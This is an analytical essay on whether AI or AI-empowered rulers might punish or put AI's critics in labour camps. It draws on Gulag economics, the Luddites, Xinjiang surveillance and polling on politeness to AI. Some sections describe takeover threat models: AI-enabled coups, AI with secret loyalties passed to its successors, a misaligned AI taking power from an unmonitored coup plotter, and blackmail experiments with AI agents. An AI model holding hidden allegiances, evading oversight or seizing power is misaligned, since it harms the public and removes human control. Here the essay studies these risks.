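The same example shows how this could happen to people. Suppose that keeping a person alive for an hour uses resources that could run a robot for 10 minutes. An hour of the person's picking saves 20 minutes of robot time, so the AI gains 10 minutes. Now suppose robots become ten times faster at both jobs without using more resources. The person still has a comparative advantage in picking fruit, but an hour of picking now saves only 2 minutes of robot time, and keeping the person alive for that hour still uses 10 minutes' worth of robot resources. An AI that cared only about output would no longer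 keep the person alive.

If people's work is worth less than their food, an AI that wants only their work has no reason to enslave them in labour camps, but it also has no reason to feed them. Yudkowsky compares this to the European settlement of the Americas, where the settlers could gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived on it.

A ruling AI might value people for something other than work. Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence could prize human experiences it cannot fully reproduce, such as falling in love or enjoying a meal. This is speculative, but such an AI would presumably want people to be free enough to have those experiences.

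### While robots are scarce

Human labour would be most useful to an AI that took power before it had enough capable robots. Robots already do a lot of repetitive factory work, but they are less dependable at varied jobs such as repairing machinery.

An AI that took over with robots like these would still need people to maintain its power stations and build more robots. It could pay them or force them, and forcing them is cheaper only if

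wage > upkeep + guarding + output lost by using force.

Suppose a free worker produces goods worth 100 a day and will do the job for 60, while a prisoner produces goods worth only 60 and costs 30 to keep and guard. The employer gains 40 from the free worker and 30 from the prisoner, so hiring is more profitable. In the Arctic, where nobody will work for less than 90, the employer gains only 10 from a free worker. Even if a prisoner there costs 40 to keep and guard, the employer gains 20, so forced labour is more profitable. The numbers are invented, but they show why a state might prefer prisoners for Arctic mines and free workers elsewhere.

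AI could make it easier to force people to work than it was under Stalin. By 1953 the Gulag had about one guard for every ten inmates, though many of the guards were prisoners themselves. Cameras and drones could replace most of them. Software could also catch false reports of work done, which were so common in the camps that prisoners had a word for them, *tufta*. But an advanced AI could probably also reward workers more easily. It might need very few resources to cure a worker's illness, and the cure might be worth years of work to the patient.

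The jobs that mattered most to a new AI ruler would be some of the hardest to force people to do. If a technician in a chip factory ruins a batch, it may be hard to tell whether she was careless or did it on purpose. A well-paid technician has less reason to sabotage the work.

Labour camps would make most sense if robots learned to guard people before they learned to do people's work. That could happen, since watching a fence is easier than rewiring a building. Until robots could guard the camps, the AI would need human guards and would have to keep them loyal. Once robots could also do the work, it would not need the prisoners. Nobody knows how long the period in between would last, but an AI that controlled the factories would have a strong reason to shorten it by building better robots.

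Even during that period, a camp run for its output would choose prisoners by what they could do. Doctors examined prisoners before the Gulag sent them to Norilsk, and those unfit for Arctic work stayed behind. Partly as a result, about 5.5 per cent of Norilsk's prisoners died per year in 1942 and 1943, compared with 25 per cent across all the camps. An AI that chose workers this way would have little use for Hinton, who is in his late seventies, but might well want a young electrician who had always been enthusiastic about AI.

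### Keeping opponents out of the way

A state that wants to isolate its opponents has a reason not to make them work. Gregory describes this as a constant problem in the Gulag. Prisoners who moved between building sites were harder to guard, and those hired out to civilian employers met ordinary citizens and had more chances to escape. The Gulag tried putting workplaces next to the camps, but this was expensive, and much of the work had to be done elsewhere.

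An AI that only wanted to stop people from interfering could confine them at home, cut off their communications and leave them idle. It would pick out those who could still do damage, whatever their past opinions.

Stalin imprisoned whole categories of people, such as priests and formerly wealthy farmers. One historian quoted by Miller and Smith says Stalin feared even enemies who did not yet know they were enemies. A ruler who can't tell who is dangerous may decide it is safer to arrest too many people. An insecure AI with poor information might likewise imprison everyone who had signed a petition against superintelligence. But the better it understood people, the less it would need such a crude test, and a superintelligence should understand them very well.

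### Frightening everyone else

Camps can also be useful to a ruler because of how they affect people outside them. Miller and Smith argue that the Gulag's main economic value was to frighten free workers into working harder for less, and that this would have been true even if the prisoners had produced nothing. In the simplest version of their model, a worker who gets caught slacking goes to prison for life. The lowest wage that keeps people working is then

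wage = *e* + *p* + (*r* × *e*) / *q*.

Here *e* is how unpleasant the work is, *p* is how good life is in prison, *r* is how heavily people discount the future, and *q* is the rate at which the state catches slackers. Suppose *e* is 10, *p* is 0, *r* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2 per year, so a slacker goes five years on average before being caught. The state has to pay 10 + 0 + 5 = 15. If it makes the camps bad enough that *p* falls to −4, it can pay 11.

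An AI could get the same saving by watching people more closely. If it caught slackers after one year on average, *q* would be 1 and the wage would be 10 + 0 + 1 = 11, with the camps no worse than before. It could still cut wages further by making the camps worse, so surveillance doesn't remove the incentive for cruelty. But lower wages only help a ruler that still employs people.

In Miller and Smith's model, fear could hold wages down, but they did not estimate how much it did. Under the model, if the threat works, nobody slacks and the camps should be nearly empty, yet the Gulag held millions. Miller and Smith explain this by arguing that Stalin was insecure because the Soviet Union had no accepted way to choose or replace a leader, so he imprisoned people more or less at random to stay in power.

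In their model, random imprisonment raises the wage the state has to pay, because people who may go to prison however hard they work have less to lose by slacking. Punishing people for their past views on AI would have a similar effect on anyone who had ever criticised it, since they could not make themselves safe by working hard now. An AI that still needed workers would therefore have another reason to offer its old critics an amnesty.

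### When camps would be useful

A ruling AI would profit from forced labour if it needed a lot of simple, easily checked work, free workers would do that work only for very high pay, and prisoners were cheap to guard but could not yet be replaced with machines. A war soon after the AI took power might create these conditions, for instance by destroying robot factories or cutting off the supply of chips. A superintelligence with a secure hold on power and a working industrial base would probably not face them for long.

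A ruling AI would fill labour camps with people who had opposed AI only if it believed they were still dangerous or if it wanted them to suffer. If it wanted them to suffer, the labour could be part of the punishment, and it wouldn't matter to the AI that a solar panel could do more work.

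## Could people who control powerful AI punish its opponents?

A government or faction that controlled powerful AI could punish people who had opposed the AI. Governments have punished opponents of new machines before, and China has used software to help decide whom to detain. No government is known to have used AI to hunt down people who dislike AI. More advanced AI would make punishing opponents easier, because a ruler would need fewer of the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to take part.

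### The Luddites

The clearest precedent is the British government's treatment of the Luddites, textile workers whose employers were using new machines to replace skilled labour and push down wages. The movement began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the Luddites broke machines, petitioned, protested in public and wrote to officials. The proclamation, written in December 1811 in the name of Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader, threatened death to anyone who informed on them.

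Before March 1812, a man who destroyed a stocking frame, a machine for knitting stockings, could be sent to a penal colony for 7 to 14 years. That month Parliament raised the penalty to death, although the poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. The act's full title includes the phrase "more exemplary Punishment", so its purpose was deterrence. But no court seems to have based a death sentence on it. Judges preferred to use older laws.

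The best-known trials took place at York in January 1813. On 8 January the authorities hanged three men for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013). Four days later the judge, Baron Thomson, sentenced 15 more men to death in a speech reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013). Ten of the 15 had robbed people's houses, in some cases only of weapons, and five had joined an armed attack on a mill. One of the robbers, John Lumb, escaped hanging after the jury recommended mercy, so 17 men were hanged in all.

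Lumb went to a colony for life instead, and the judge sent six other men abroad for seven years. Transported convicts generally had to work for the colonial government or for settlers, so these seven men are probably the closest historical match for people sent to a labour camp for opposing a technology.

### Acts and opinions

Most of the York sentences punished acts. Murder and robbing a house at night were capital crimes whatever the offender thought of machinery. Nobody was hanged just for believing that machines harmed textile workers, though the judge called that belief "a strange delusion" and hoped the hangings would warn others against joining groups like the Luddites.

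The six men transported for seven years are a harder case. They were convicted of administering a secret oath, or of helping to do so. The oath bound people to join a society for disturbing the peace and never to reveal what they knew about it. The judge conceded that, strictly speaking, this did not make the men accessories to the attacks. He also criticised the politics of one of them, John Baines the elder, who had boasted that his eyes had been open for 23 years. The judge said Baines preferred anarchy to order. All six received the maximum sentence, so there is no sign that Baines's opinions cost him extra years. Still, the government had gone from punishing people who broke machines to punishing people who organised, and a harsher government could have gone on to punish people who merely agreed with them.

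The British government did not go that far. The court released 13 other prisoners without trial because the prosecution had decided that other people had controlled them.

A government today could treat opponents of AI in much the same way. It could prosecute sabotage at a data centre under ordinary criminal law, and then treat membership of a protest group as evidence of a plot. The Luddites' oaths made them hard to find, and the prosecution at York relied partly on evidence from two accomplices, whereas a modern government could search phone records.

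### From data to detention in Xinjiang

The best-documented use of software to choose people for detention is in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, live. After riots in 2009 and a series of deadly attacks from 2013, the government imposed increasingly strict controls on them, and from 2017 it detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in what it called vocational training centres. By credible estimates, the camps held up to one million people.

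Police in Xinjiang used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, obtained a copy of the app that officers used to communicate with the system and hired a security company to reverse-engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the organisation's report on the results, shows most of the steps from collecting people's data to detaining them.

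In the first stage, cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones recorded where people went. Officials added details during visits to people's homes, including their blood type, the colour of their car and their height to the nearest centimetre. The system linked all this to each person's national identity number.

Next, the software searched for anything it was programmed to treat as suspicious. Much of it seems to have followed simple if-then rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the system called for an investigation of the driver. Using more electricity than normal could also attract attention, as could using any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

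The system then sent a task to a local officer's phone. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, sometimes searched their phone, and recorded on a form whether they seemed suspicious. Officials considered the flag alongside other information and decided whether to detain the person. Human Rights Watch found no sign that courts or prosecutors took part in the decision.

All this could happen quickly. ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, obtained secret police bulletins from June 2017. According to one, the system had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week. Officials sent 15,683 (64 per cent) of them to camps and formally arrested another 706. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Some of the rest had disappeared, and others had died but somebody else was still using their identity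 cards. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication", but experts who examined them for the journalists judged them authentic.

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, gives the reasons in individual cases. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a woman it calls Ms. T, whom the system flagged for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

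### How much the software decided

James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined the leaked documents for ICIJ, said the system replaced human judgement with artificial intelligence. But Human Rights Watch thought it might be cruder than the authorities claimed, and noted that it depended on huge numbers of officials to gather data and follow up on its alerts.

An official who had worked with the system gave Human Rights Watch an account that supports the second view. At first, he and his colleagues arrested people they connected with terrorism. Later they had quotas to fill, so they picked up drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who argued, and accused them of extremism. Later still, they grew tired or felt guilty. When the system lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had just been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they wrote down that everything was fine.

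So the software supplied names, but officials sometimes detained people without its help and sometimes protected people it had flagged. This means a government doesn't need a superintelligence to run a large system of camps. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems under different kinds of government, reached a similar conclusion about repression more generally. The features that made a system useful for repression, such as weak oversight and pooling data from many sources, did not depend on advanced or accurate AI. The study found them in democracies as well as autocracies.

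### How forced labour came in

Some detainees went from the camps to factories. The camp manual that ICIJ obtained required everyone who finished the initial training to spend another three to six months learning work skills, under the slogan "one cohort graduates, one cohort finds employment". It also required local police to keep former detainees in sight for a year. Ms. T's sister heard that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. Ms. T had been training for a different career before her detention, and her sister believes she had no choice about the factory job.

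Many more people entered forced labour without going through a camp, under a government programme that moves rural workers into jobs in Xinjiang and elsewhere in China. United Nations experts said in OHCHR's *China* (2026) that fear of punishment and arbitrary detention kept people in the programme from refusing or changing their work. The camps therefore put pressure on people outside them, as Miller and Smith argue the Gulag did.

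Research from 2023 suggested that the government had closed or converted many of the camps while expanding the transfers, according to a group of human rights organisations in End Uyghur Forced Labour's *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026). The transfers reached 3.05 million by the third quarter of 2023 and, according to testimony published in April 2026, a record 3.4 million by 2025. The 2023 figure counts transfers, so it includes a worker twice if officials moved them twice. A monitoring system now tracks hundreds of thousands of households to stop people leaving their assigned jobs. *UN experts alarmed by China forced labour allegations* reports that China's foreign ministry has called the claims of forced labour "totally groundless".

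Officials in at least one county, Turpan, used the surveillance platform to choose politically reliable people for the transfers. This is almost the opposite of the labour-camp story, in which the ruler sends its worst enemies to work.

### Whom the system targeted

The authorities targeted Uyghurs on the Aksu list for practising Islam, travelling, having relatives abroad or knowing somebody already under suspicion. Opposition to AI was not among the listed reasons for detention. They detained one man for studying the Quran in the 1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the people on the list, but did not accuse even these people of violence.

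One item on the list does apply to people who avoid technology. The authorities were suspicious of anyone who went "off grid", for instance by repeatedly switching off their phone. They thought these people might be hiding something, and didn't care about their views on phones. But a government could use the same approach to identify even those opponents of AI who quietly decline to use it. If nearly everyone else talks to an AI assistant that reports to the police, the few people without one will stand out.

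The case of the man who studied the Quran also shows that a government with good records can punish behaviour that was harmless when it happened. Signatures on a petition against superintelligence would be much easier to find than evidence of a religious lesson 30 years ago. So a government that already wanted to punish AI's critics could probably identify many of them with the software China had in 2017, though it would still need people to arrest and guard them.

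### A ruler who needs fewer people

Repression has long depended on people to carry it out, and the tired officials in Xinjiang show how that limits it. An AI doing their job would not get tired, and it would have no qualms about the work unless its developers had given it some.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. If AI systems and robots did this work and all obeyed one person, that person would need hardly anyone else's consent. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

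In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explained how this would change a coup. In an ordinary military coup, the plotters have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. Soldiers don't want to shoot one another, so most join whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce victory, and why a small part of the army can succeed if nobody else dares to object. But soldiers belong to the society they live in, and the plotters need its cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually had to return power to civilians because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country.

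Robots could remove both difficulties. They wouldn't share people's reluctance to fire on their neighbours, and they could replace workers who refused to cooperate. Davidson points out that it might be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the president's orders.

A plotter might not need open control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe secret loyalties, in which an AI appears to serve the public but has a hidden allegiance to one person, such as the head of the company that built it. If that AI helped to design its successors, it could pass the allegiance on. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10 per cent of a robot army on his side if the other 90 per cent had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

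The third danger in their report is exclusive access. A president trying to end the courts' independence, for instance, might have an AI strategist far better than any his opponents had. Davidson considers this kind of gradual takeover by an elected leader more plausible than a military coup in an established democracy, because it has happened more often. His main example is Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

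*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that after a takeover, a ruler with a robot police force could suppress an uprising without worrying whether the police would obey. He might also have a reason to go after some of AI's critics. Someone who had campaigned against autonomous weapons would have tried to prevent what brought him to power, and might still be able to persuade others to resist. A novelist who refuses to write with AI would be no threat, but he might punish her anyway, because people hold grudges and a ruler who no longer needed anyone's approval would have little to restrain him.

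### Would the machines stay loyal?

One objection is that a dictator could not rely on machines either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they depend on loyalty, honour and willingness to sacrifice, which an AI can only simulate. AI agents might break the law or undermine the regime, and the usual threats and rewards would not work on them.

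This is a real problem for a dictator, but simulated loyalty might be enough, because he needs the robots to obey whether or not they feel anything. The objection is strongest if the AI has goals of its own. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that somebody attempting a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power. He would have to trust the AI, because most of the people who could monitor it would oppose the coup. Both he and his opponents might then end up at the mercy of the AI.

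AI companies could also train their models to refuse to help with a coup. One reader suggested that developers should never produce a version without this training, even for internal use, and the reply called this plausible. However, a government could try to overrule the developers. The US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to remove protections that prevented the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*.

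Another reader worried that the warning itself could do harm. A leader who believes that someone will use AI to seize power may install loyal people at the AI companies to try to ensure that whoever does so is an ally. Someone replied that such alliances break easily, so a leader would do better to join everyone else in preventing a coup. The response was that some leaders don't see this, since both superpowers spent the Cold War supporting dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

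Nobody knows how likely such a coup is. The report makes a good case that AI could remove the human obstacles to one, but this is a forecast about machines that don't exist yet. AI might also help courts, journalists and rival politicians stop a takeover.

### When the state no longer needs workers

Even without a coup, a government might stop caring what its citizens want. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this risk to what happens in countries that live off oil or minerals. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, since that makes them more productive. A government that gets its money from a mine has much less reason to, and its people often stay poor. Drago and Laine think AI could put every country in this position. If machines did nearly all the work, states and companies would get their income from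 whoever owned the machines, and would lose their incentive to look after anyone else.

In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse extends the argument to civil rights. He draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought modern societies hold individual rights almost sacred because everyone depends on the work of so many others. When a few thousand airport security staff stay home, air travel breaks down. Woodhouse argues that if nobody's work mattered, strikes would achieve nothing and the state would have no reason to make concessions.

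Suppose imprisoning a critic costs a government 50 a year: 20 for the prison and 30 in tax she would have paid. If machines do all the work, she pays no tax anyway, and automated guards might reduce the prison cost to 5, so the total might fall to 5. But the government also gains less by silencing her, because she can no longer organise a strike that hurts it.

Under the intelligence curse, the people who control AI would therefore lose less by punishing opponents, but would gain no motive to do it. The theory mostly predicts neglect, which would affect people who had welcomed AI as much as those who had fought it. Forced labour would become pointless, as it would under a ruling AI, because machines would do the work better.

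There are good objections to the argument. A reader of Woodhouse's essay called the idea of AI taking every job a Silicon Valley fantasy. If enough people keep jobs that matter, they also keep their bargaining power. Resource wealth doesn't always ruin a country. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly. Democracies also give rights to retired people and others who do no paid work. Woodhouse could answer that these people are safe only because workers and voters protect them, but that would mean conceding that votes matter as well as work.

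Drago and Laine are less pessimistic than Woodhouse. In the introduction to *The Intelligence Curse*, they say this future isn't inevitable and call for stronger democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically useful.

### Losing a job for refusing AI

Most penalties for refusing to use AI now come from employers. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online retail company Shopify, told his staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given his engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who didn't and had no good excuse. Eric Vaughan of the software company IgniteTech says he replaced nearly 80 per cent of his staff after many of them resisted AI. All three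 accounts come from the executives themselves, who may want to sound decisive, and they don't show how common such dismissals are.

Losing a job can do serious harm, but it isn't persecution. Coinbase can't imprison a programmer or stop her from working for another company, and she can still say what she likes about AI. Coinbase is also objecting to how she works and probably doesn't care about her opinions. An engineer who despised AI would have kept his job if he had used it.

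The difference becomes smaller when one employer controls most of the jobs. In communist Czechoslovakia, many people who signed Charter 77, a declaration calling for human rights, lost their professions. The state that punished them was also almost the only employer, so they could not go elsewhere. Companies that require AI today are not acting together. But if nearly all companies required it, someone who refused on principle would struggle to find work, even though nobody had set out to punish her.

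### AI's critics today

There is little sign of organised repression of AI's critics, at least in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both main parties. Not all of these people oppose AI, and many presumably use it, but a government that wanted to punish everyone who thinks AI is developing too fast would have to punish most US adults.

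Critics also take part openly in politics. Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development, sits in Congress. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well in the November 2026 elections, while those funded by the AI industry did poorly. Critics can still face pressure that falls short of punishment. After the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, the company's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible", though his remark didn't stop that conversation.

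This is good evidence about the present but weaker about the future. The critics are safe partly because they have votes, courts and a free press, which a ruler with a loyal AI workforce might be able to ignore.

The prosecution over the attack on Altman's home concerns alleged violence. According to Gizmodo, the authorities charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with throwing an incendiary device at the house. He allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document, which may help prosecutors establish a motive, but throwing a firebomb at a house is a crime regardless of the thrower's views on AI.

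## How many people expect AI to take revenge, and why?

It is hard to say how many people expect AI to take revenge, because pollsters have asked about slightly different things. In one survey, 12 per cent of AI users in the United States and Britain said they were polite to AI in case of a robot uprising. In another, 39 per cent of Americans thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day count. Neither figure measures how many people expect AI to put humans in labour camps, and some respondents were joking. Stories, religion and guilt, among other things, could explain the idea's appeal, but researchers have tested few of these explanations directly.

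### Polite in case of an uprising

The best-known figures come from a survey that the publisher Future ran in December 2024, with 510 respondents in the US and 518 in the UK. Some news reports put the share who feared an uprising at 12 per cent, and others at 18 per cent. *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, an article on Future's website TechRadar, gives enough detail to work out what each number means. The last two rows of this table can be calculated from the others.

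| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 510 | 518 |
| Respondents who use AI | 51% | 45% |
| AI users who are polite to it | 67% | 71% |
| Polite users who are polite in case of an uprising | 18% | 17% |
| The same people as a share of all AI users | 12% | 12% |
| The same people as a share of all respondents | 6% | 5% |

The 18 per cent figure is a share of polite American users, while the 12 per cent figure is a share of all users. TechRadar describes the 12 per cent as a share of "respondents", but about half the respondents didn't use AI. That 12 per cent is roughly 60 people.

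Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* supports this reading. Besides the 12 per cent, it reports that about 55 per cent were simply polite, 20 per cent skipped politeness to save time and 13 per cent thought AI didn't deserve it. The four groups add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for people who don't use AI.

Tom's Guide also says that the 12 per cent was down from 18 per cent in the previous survey (not the same 18 per cent as the one mentioned earlier). The fall is doubtful because Tom's Guide puts the total share of polite users at 67 per cent in both surveys, whereas TechRadar reported that it had risen by 3 points in the US and 11 in the UK.

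Other outlets have added to the confusion. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* applies the 12 per cent to polite Americans. That can't be right, because 82 per cent of them said they were just being nice, which would leave 6 per cent with no reason at all. TechRadar's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* gives the same 70 and 12 per cent but dates the survey to February 2026. This is probably the old survey with the wrong date.

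### Behaviour that will one day count

The 39 per cent figure comes from an online survey of 2,000 Americans that the polling company Talker Research ran in June 2024. It is the share who thought that past behaviour towards AI, Alexa, Siri and robots would one day "be taken into account somehow". That wording doesn't mention punishment, and it would also cover a reward for good manners or an employer reading old chat logs. The respondents had signed up to take surveys for small rewards, and the company didn't weight the results to match the population.

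When Talker Research asked polite users why they were polite, the most common answer, given by 68 per cent, was "it's just my way". Many people may therefore think their manners will count but be polite for other reasons.

In March 2026 the company surveyed another 2,000 Americans, all office workers who had used AI, and found that 86 per cent said "please" and "thank you" to it. One of them hoped to be "remembered positively when our robot overlords take over", which Talker Research labelled "survival humor". It did not report how many others gave that reason.

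*To thank AI, or not to thank, that is the question* (Zhu and Chu, 2025) analysed 287 answers to a question on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, about whether people should thank AI. Sixty-four per cent of the answers were in favour and 21 per cent were against. The supporters' most common reason was that thanks might lead to better answers, better models or a better future for humanity. Thanking AI in case it became sentient was a close second, though Zhu and Chu call this "almost a satirical take". Some opponents worried that being too nice to AI was dangerous because it might take people's jobs. People who choose to answer a question like this are probably more interested in AI than most, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the Chinese public thinks.

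Fear of AI in general is much more common. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, in which 69 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) repeats the results of a Politico survey of 2,064 US adults that September. Of those, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent saw a moderate or significant risk that it would.

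People with these fears already believe in an AI powerful enough to take revenge. But someone who thinks AI will kill everybody doesn't expect it to single out its critics. To find out how many people expect revenge, a pollster would have to ask whether AI will treat its former opponents worse than its former supporters, and then whether the respondent was serious.

### Reading human motives into machines

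People tend to anthropomorphize, or attribute human traits to things that aren't human. *Beyond the Machine*, a research review, argues that AI is especially likely to trigger this because it seems to respond and adapt like a person in conversation. Zhu and Chu connect their results to work from the 1990s by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people treated computers much as they would treat other people. Someone who talks to a chatbot like a colleague may also assume that it will remember an insult as a colleague would.

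People even blame machines that they don't think have minds. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, studied the views of 3,559 people on automated systems that had done wrong. The participants wanted to punish the systems, although they did not think that the systems had any mental state or that the punishment would deter anyone or achieve retribution. People who feel this way may also find it easy to imagine a machine punishing them, but Lima and colleagues didn't test this.

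Other experiments suggest that people feel more threatened by an AI's independence than by its capacity for feelings such as resentment. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave 2,702 people short descriptions of an AI that was autonomous (it governed itself), sentient (it could feel), both, or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to make people think that it had a mind and that AI deserved moral concern, but describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Sentience had an inconsistent effect on how threatening AI seemed.

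Resentment is a feeling, so people who mainly feared revenge should have found the sentient AI more alarming. Participants instead seem to have worried more about an AI that acts without human control. But the experiments measured threat in general and didn't ask about revenge, so some participants may have had it in mind.

Many critics blame the way people write about AI, with phrases such as "the model thinks". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 people. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. For instance, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the neutral version referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording had little or no effect on people's opinions, including whether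 they thought humans might lose control of AI.

The remaining 97 participants read articles that warned of catastrophic harm from AI, and their opinions did shift. They also began to use more human-like language about AI. So fear of AI may be part of the reason people describe it as a person. Hou and colleagues point out that years of human-like descriptions could still have an effect that would not show up in a single session.

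Anthropomorphism is a plausible part of the explanation, but none of this research measures how many people conclude that an AI will hold grudges because it talks like a person. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), few studies have directly examined even the broader question of why AI seems conscious to people.

### A century of stories

Stories about vengeful machines are as old as the word "robot", which first appeared in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). Čapek's robots are artificial workers, and their name comes from *robota*, a Czech word for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The robots rebel and kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. Alquist was an opponent of the technology who had prayed for God to destroy the work of the robots' makers.

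Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is closer to the fear of endless punishment. A military supercomputer called AM kills all of humanity except five people, whom it keeps alive and tortures for 109 years. AM gains nothing from this, so it clearly acts out of revenge, unlike the AI agents in the blackmail experiments. But it hates people for creating it with a mind and no freedom to use it. Its victims had not opposed AI, and supporting AI would not have protected them.

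People who joke about an uprising often mention fiction. Scientific American quoted an X user who wrote that anyone who doesn't thank ChatGPT has "clearly never seen a sci-fi movie". A TechRadar writer brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* when commenting on Future's survey. But Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) found that only about one in ten US adults think first of robots and science fiction when they think of AI.

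The idea that AI will take revenge resembles familiar stories, but it is harder to show that those stories made anyone believe it. People may refer to films only because they are well known. The warnings that changed opinions in Hou and colleagues' experiment were non-fiction. A similar experiment using stories about vengeful AI would better test whether fiction has this effect.

### Judgement and hell

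Roko's basilisk has a lot in common with Christian ideas of judgement. Both involve a powerful being that rewards or torments people for what they did, even after death. Roko also exempted people who had never heard of the threat, which recalls an old debate among theologians about the fate of those who never heard the gospel.

The anthropologist Beth Singler examined these parallels in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. Singler treats expectations of a superintelligence with its own aims as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in a setting that people regard as secular. She finds the case striking because the basilisk appeared in a community that wanted to perfect human reason and looked down on religion.

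The threat of AI punishment may resemble hell because people who grew up with the idea of hell reused it, perhaps without noticing. Or anyone who tries to invent the most powerful threat possible may end up with something like hell, because the most frightening judge is one who knows everything and can hurt you forever. Roko arrived at his version through decision theory, which fits the second explanation, but he almost certainly knew about hell, so the first could also apply.

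Religious readings also help explain why the AI in these stories cares about loyalty. Many gods sort people into the faithful and the unfaithful, but an AI that wanted only resources would have no reason to do so. In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic convention, Wendland (2022) said that the founders of Way of the Future expected their AI god to show them gratitude for creating it.

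### Guilt about how people treat AI

Wendland also described some popular stories in which a superintelligence gets rid of humanity. In only one does it do so to punish us for our "shameful behavior". In others it is protecting itself from people who might unplug it, or has calculated that the world would run better without us.

Some people talk about AI as a victim. Clark (2026) asked in the headline of a *Tech Terror* column whether "enslaved" AIs would be justified in going rogue. Pauketat and colleagues note that many people think sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030. Anyone who believes that and knows that companies make AI work without pay or rest might well feel uneasy about what it would do if it became free. In the play *R.U.R.*, robots made to work for humans revolt against them.

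The evidence that guilt makes people expect revenge is weak, though. In Talker Research's 2024 survey, 48 per cent said AI deserved politeness, but that doesn't mean they felt guilty. Meanwhile, 27 per cent thought it was fine to be rude because AI has no feelings. If guilt were the cause, people who swear at chatbots and think chatbots can suffer should be the most worried. We can't check this with Future's published figures, because they include fear of an uprising only as a reason for being polite.

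Guilt would also explain a fear of punishment for mistreating AI better than a fear of punishment for refusing to use it.

### Why people say it

People can repeat the threat without believing it, and the best-documented reason is humour. Scientific American calls the advice to be nice to chatbots a "running gag" that began with the release of ChatGPT, and Tom's Guide describes the fear in Future's survey as "tongue-in-cheek". These are journalists' judgements, and neither article reports that respondents were asked whether they were joking, but an answer about robot overlords is hard to read as serious.

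Some people might also make the threat to show which side they are on. Promising to serve future AI overlords is an easy way to show enthusiasm for the technology, as Grimes did in character in her song. People on the other side have their own signals, such as the insult "clankers" for robots and AI systems. Group loyalty is a reasonable guess at why some people repeat the threat, but none of the surveys included a question about it.

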